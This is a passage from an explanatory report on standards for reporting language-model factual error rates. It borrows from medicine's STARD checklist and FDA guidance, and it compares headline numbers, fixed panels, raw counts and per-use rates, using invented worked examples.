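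NIST's documents are voluntary, and they do not require a lab to count factual errors per claim, response or task.

### Reporting standards in medicine

Medical journals faced a similar variety of reports on diagnostic tests. Their main response was STARD, a checklist of what a study of a test's accuracy should report. Bossuyt and colleagues published the current version, STARD 2015, which has 30 items. It does not ask for a particular level of accuracy or a single score. It asks for enough information that a reader can judge the result and calculate other measures from it. Many of the items have a clear counterpart for language models:

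| STARD 2015 asks for | Counterpart for a language model |
|---|---|
| How participants were chosen, and whether they were a random, consecutive or convenience sample | Whether prompts came from ordinary traffic, flagged conversations or a benchmark |
| The test, in enough detail to repeat it | Model version, reasoning effort, instructions and search |
| The reference standard and the reason for choosing it | The evidence and grader used to decide whether a claim is true |
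| Whether the people judging the reference standard knew the test result | Whether graders knew which model wrote the answer |
| The handling of indeterminate results and missing data | The handling of claims that nobody could confirm, abstentions and failed runs |
| The flow of participants through the study | The number of prompts collected, excluded, answered and graded |
| How severe the disease was in those who had it | The number of major and minor errors |
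| A table of test results against the reference standard | The grader's verdicts against human verdicts |
| Accuracy with confidence intervals | Error rates with intervals that allow for clustering |

Most of these items take a lab little extra work to report, because it must already have the information to run the test. The exceptions are human verdicts and, if nobody has yet graded the responses by severity, the count of major errors. The checklist's weakness is that authors can ignore it. Many published studies of diagnostic tests still leave out items on the STARD checklist, even though journals ask authors to follow it.

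The FDA's 2007 guidance is also a set of recommendations, but the FDA can raise them when a manufacturer asks it to approve or clear a test. The guidance gives advice on reference standards and warns manufacturers not to discard results that are neither positive nor negative. For a language model, the equivalent results are claims that a grader could not settle. Such claims made up 42% of the sample that people checked for VeriScore, so leaving them out without saying so would hide a large part of the result.

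The FDA also warns against "discrepant resolution", in which researchers recheck only the cases where two tests disagree and then correct the results. AI evaluators do something similar when they ask people to check only the claims that a grading model flagged. Suppose a grader checks 1,000 claims and flags 50 as false, and a person then finds that 20 of the 50 are true. The measured error rate drops from 5% to 3%. But if 19 of the other 950 claims are false, the true rate is 4.9%, close to the original figure. The human check can only lower the measured rate, because it removes false alarms without looking for missed errors. Evaluators can avoid this by also checking a random sample of the unflagged claims, as Masimov and colleagues did in their cardiology audit.

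### Competing ways to report

People who want better reporting could ask for one headline number, a fixed panel of rates, raw counts, or separate rates for each use. An invented test of 1,000 responses shows how much depends on the choice:

| | Everyday questions | Medical, legal and financial questions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Abstentions | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Responses with any error | 80 | 60 | 140 |
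| Responses with a major error | 16 | 20 | 36 |
| Claims | 6,400 | 2,400 | 8,800 |
| False claims | 100 | 96 | 196 |

A lab could truthfully advertise an error rate of 2.2% (false claims), 3.6% (responses with a major error) or 14% (responses with any error). A critic could just as truthfully cite 35%, the share of answers to medical, legal and financial questions that contained an error (60 of 170).

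A single headline number is the easiest for the public to remember and for a lab to publish. It can also be enough for a company narrowing a long list of models to two or three, if one organization tested them all in the same way. But a hospital or law firm can learn little from it about how a model would perform in its own work, and a regulator who sees only that number cannot check whether the lab picked the unit that made its model look best.

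The headline figure is also the easiest to game. OpenAI's launch post for Astra gave each model's maximum score at any reasoning effort. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Forlini that companies can rerun a test under different conditions to get a better score, a practice known as "benchmaxxing". Even without changing the conditions, a lab can benefit from chance. If a model's true error rate is 4%, and its developer runs five tests of 1,000 new questions each and publishes the best result, that result will be about 3.3% on average. A rule requiring labs to report every run, or to choose in advance which run to report, would stop this.

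**A fixed panel** would have every lab publish the same few rates on the same kinds of questions. The panel could include the claim error rate, the response error rate, the share of responses with a major error and the share of questions the model declined. Its main advantage is that gaming one rate tends to show up in another. Padding a response with easy facts lowers the claim error rate but not the response error rate. Declining difficult questions lowers both error rates but raises the share declined.

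Regulators could easily enforce a panel of rates, since anyone can see when a required figure is missing. Organizations could compare models from different labs without first working out what each lab meant by its figures. Most individual users would probably look at only one of the rates, so someone would still have to decide which to show first.

The cost comes from repeating the tests. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists 16 Gemini model cards that Google published or updated between February and early November 2026. Grading claims by severity for each one would take a lot of work, especially if people had to check the grading model each time. Labs would also be tempted to train on the panel's questions if they were public. Keeping them secret would require an independent body to hold them, pay for new ones and run the tests.

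Readers can use **raw counts** to calculate whichever rate they need. From the table above, a law firm whose questions are 90% high-stakes could estimate that 28% of its responses would contain an error, twice the overall rate. A publisher could calculate that responses with an error contained 1.4 false claims on average. A regulator could check any percentage in the lab's advertising against the counts. With a file containing one row per response, researchers could also measure how strongly errors cluster. The file would not need to include any text from users' conversations.

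Publishing the file would take a lab little effort, though it risks embarrassment. Readers would have a harder time, because few people will download a file to find out whether they can trust a chatbot. They would depend on journalists, testing firms or consumer groups to do the arithmetic, and those groups could choose a flattering or alarming denominator just as a lab could.

Counts are harder to manipulate than percentages, but a lab can still decide what to leave out before counting. If it excluded 50 responses because the grader was unsure, and 30 of those contained an error, the response error rate in the example would fall from 14% to 11.6%. STARD's record of how many cases entered and left the study would show the exclusions.

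**Rates for each use** are based on the damage an error can do. *Defining hallucination is not straightforward* (Reiter, 2025) gives the example of a summary of a medical consultation. Wrongly stating that the patient was vomiting may lead to the wrong care, while wrongly stating that the patient's wife was vomiting will probably not matter. In tourism, it is more useful to distinguish errors that hurt the business from those that do not. The developer of a general model cannot define a "major error" that suits both a hospital and a travel agency.

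For an organization that already knows how it wants to use a model, the most informative error rate is one measured on its own kind of work. The test can include the organization's own questions, documents and staff checks. A medical regulator would also want a rate measured this way, since it approves a product for a stated use. But every new use needs its own test and experts. A large hospital group can afford that, while a small clinic would have to rely on the vendor's figures. Individual users have no fixed use, and may ask about cooking and a medical symptom within the same hour.

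Tailored rates also make it easiest for vendors to choose a favorable definition. A vendor can define the use narrowly, as Workado's case suggests, or count very few errors as "severe". Pieces had a severity system designed for hospital summaries, and the attorney general had to investigate the company to find out how it worked. If vendors published their criteria with graded examples and the rate for errors of every severity, a hospital could see how many errors the definition leaves out.
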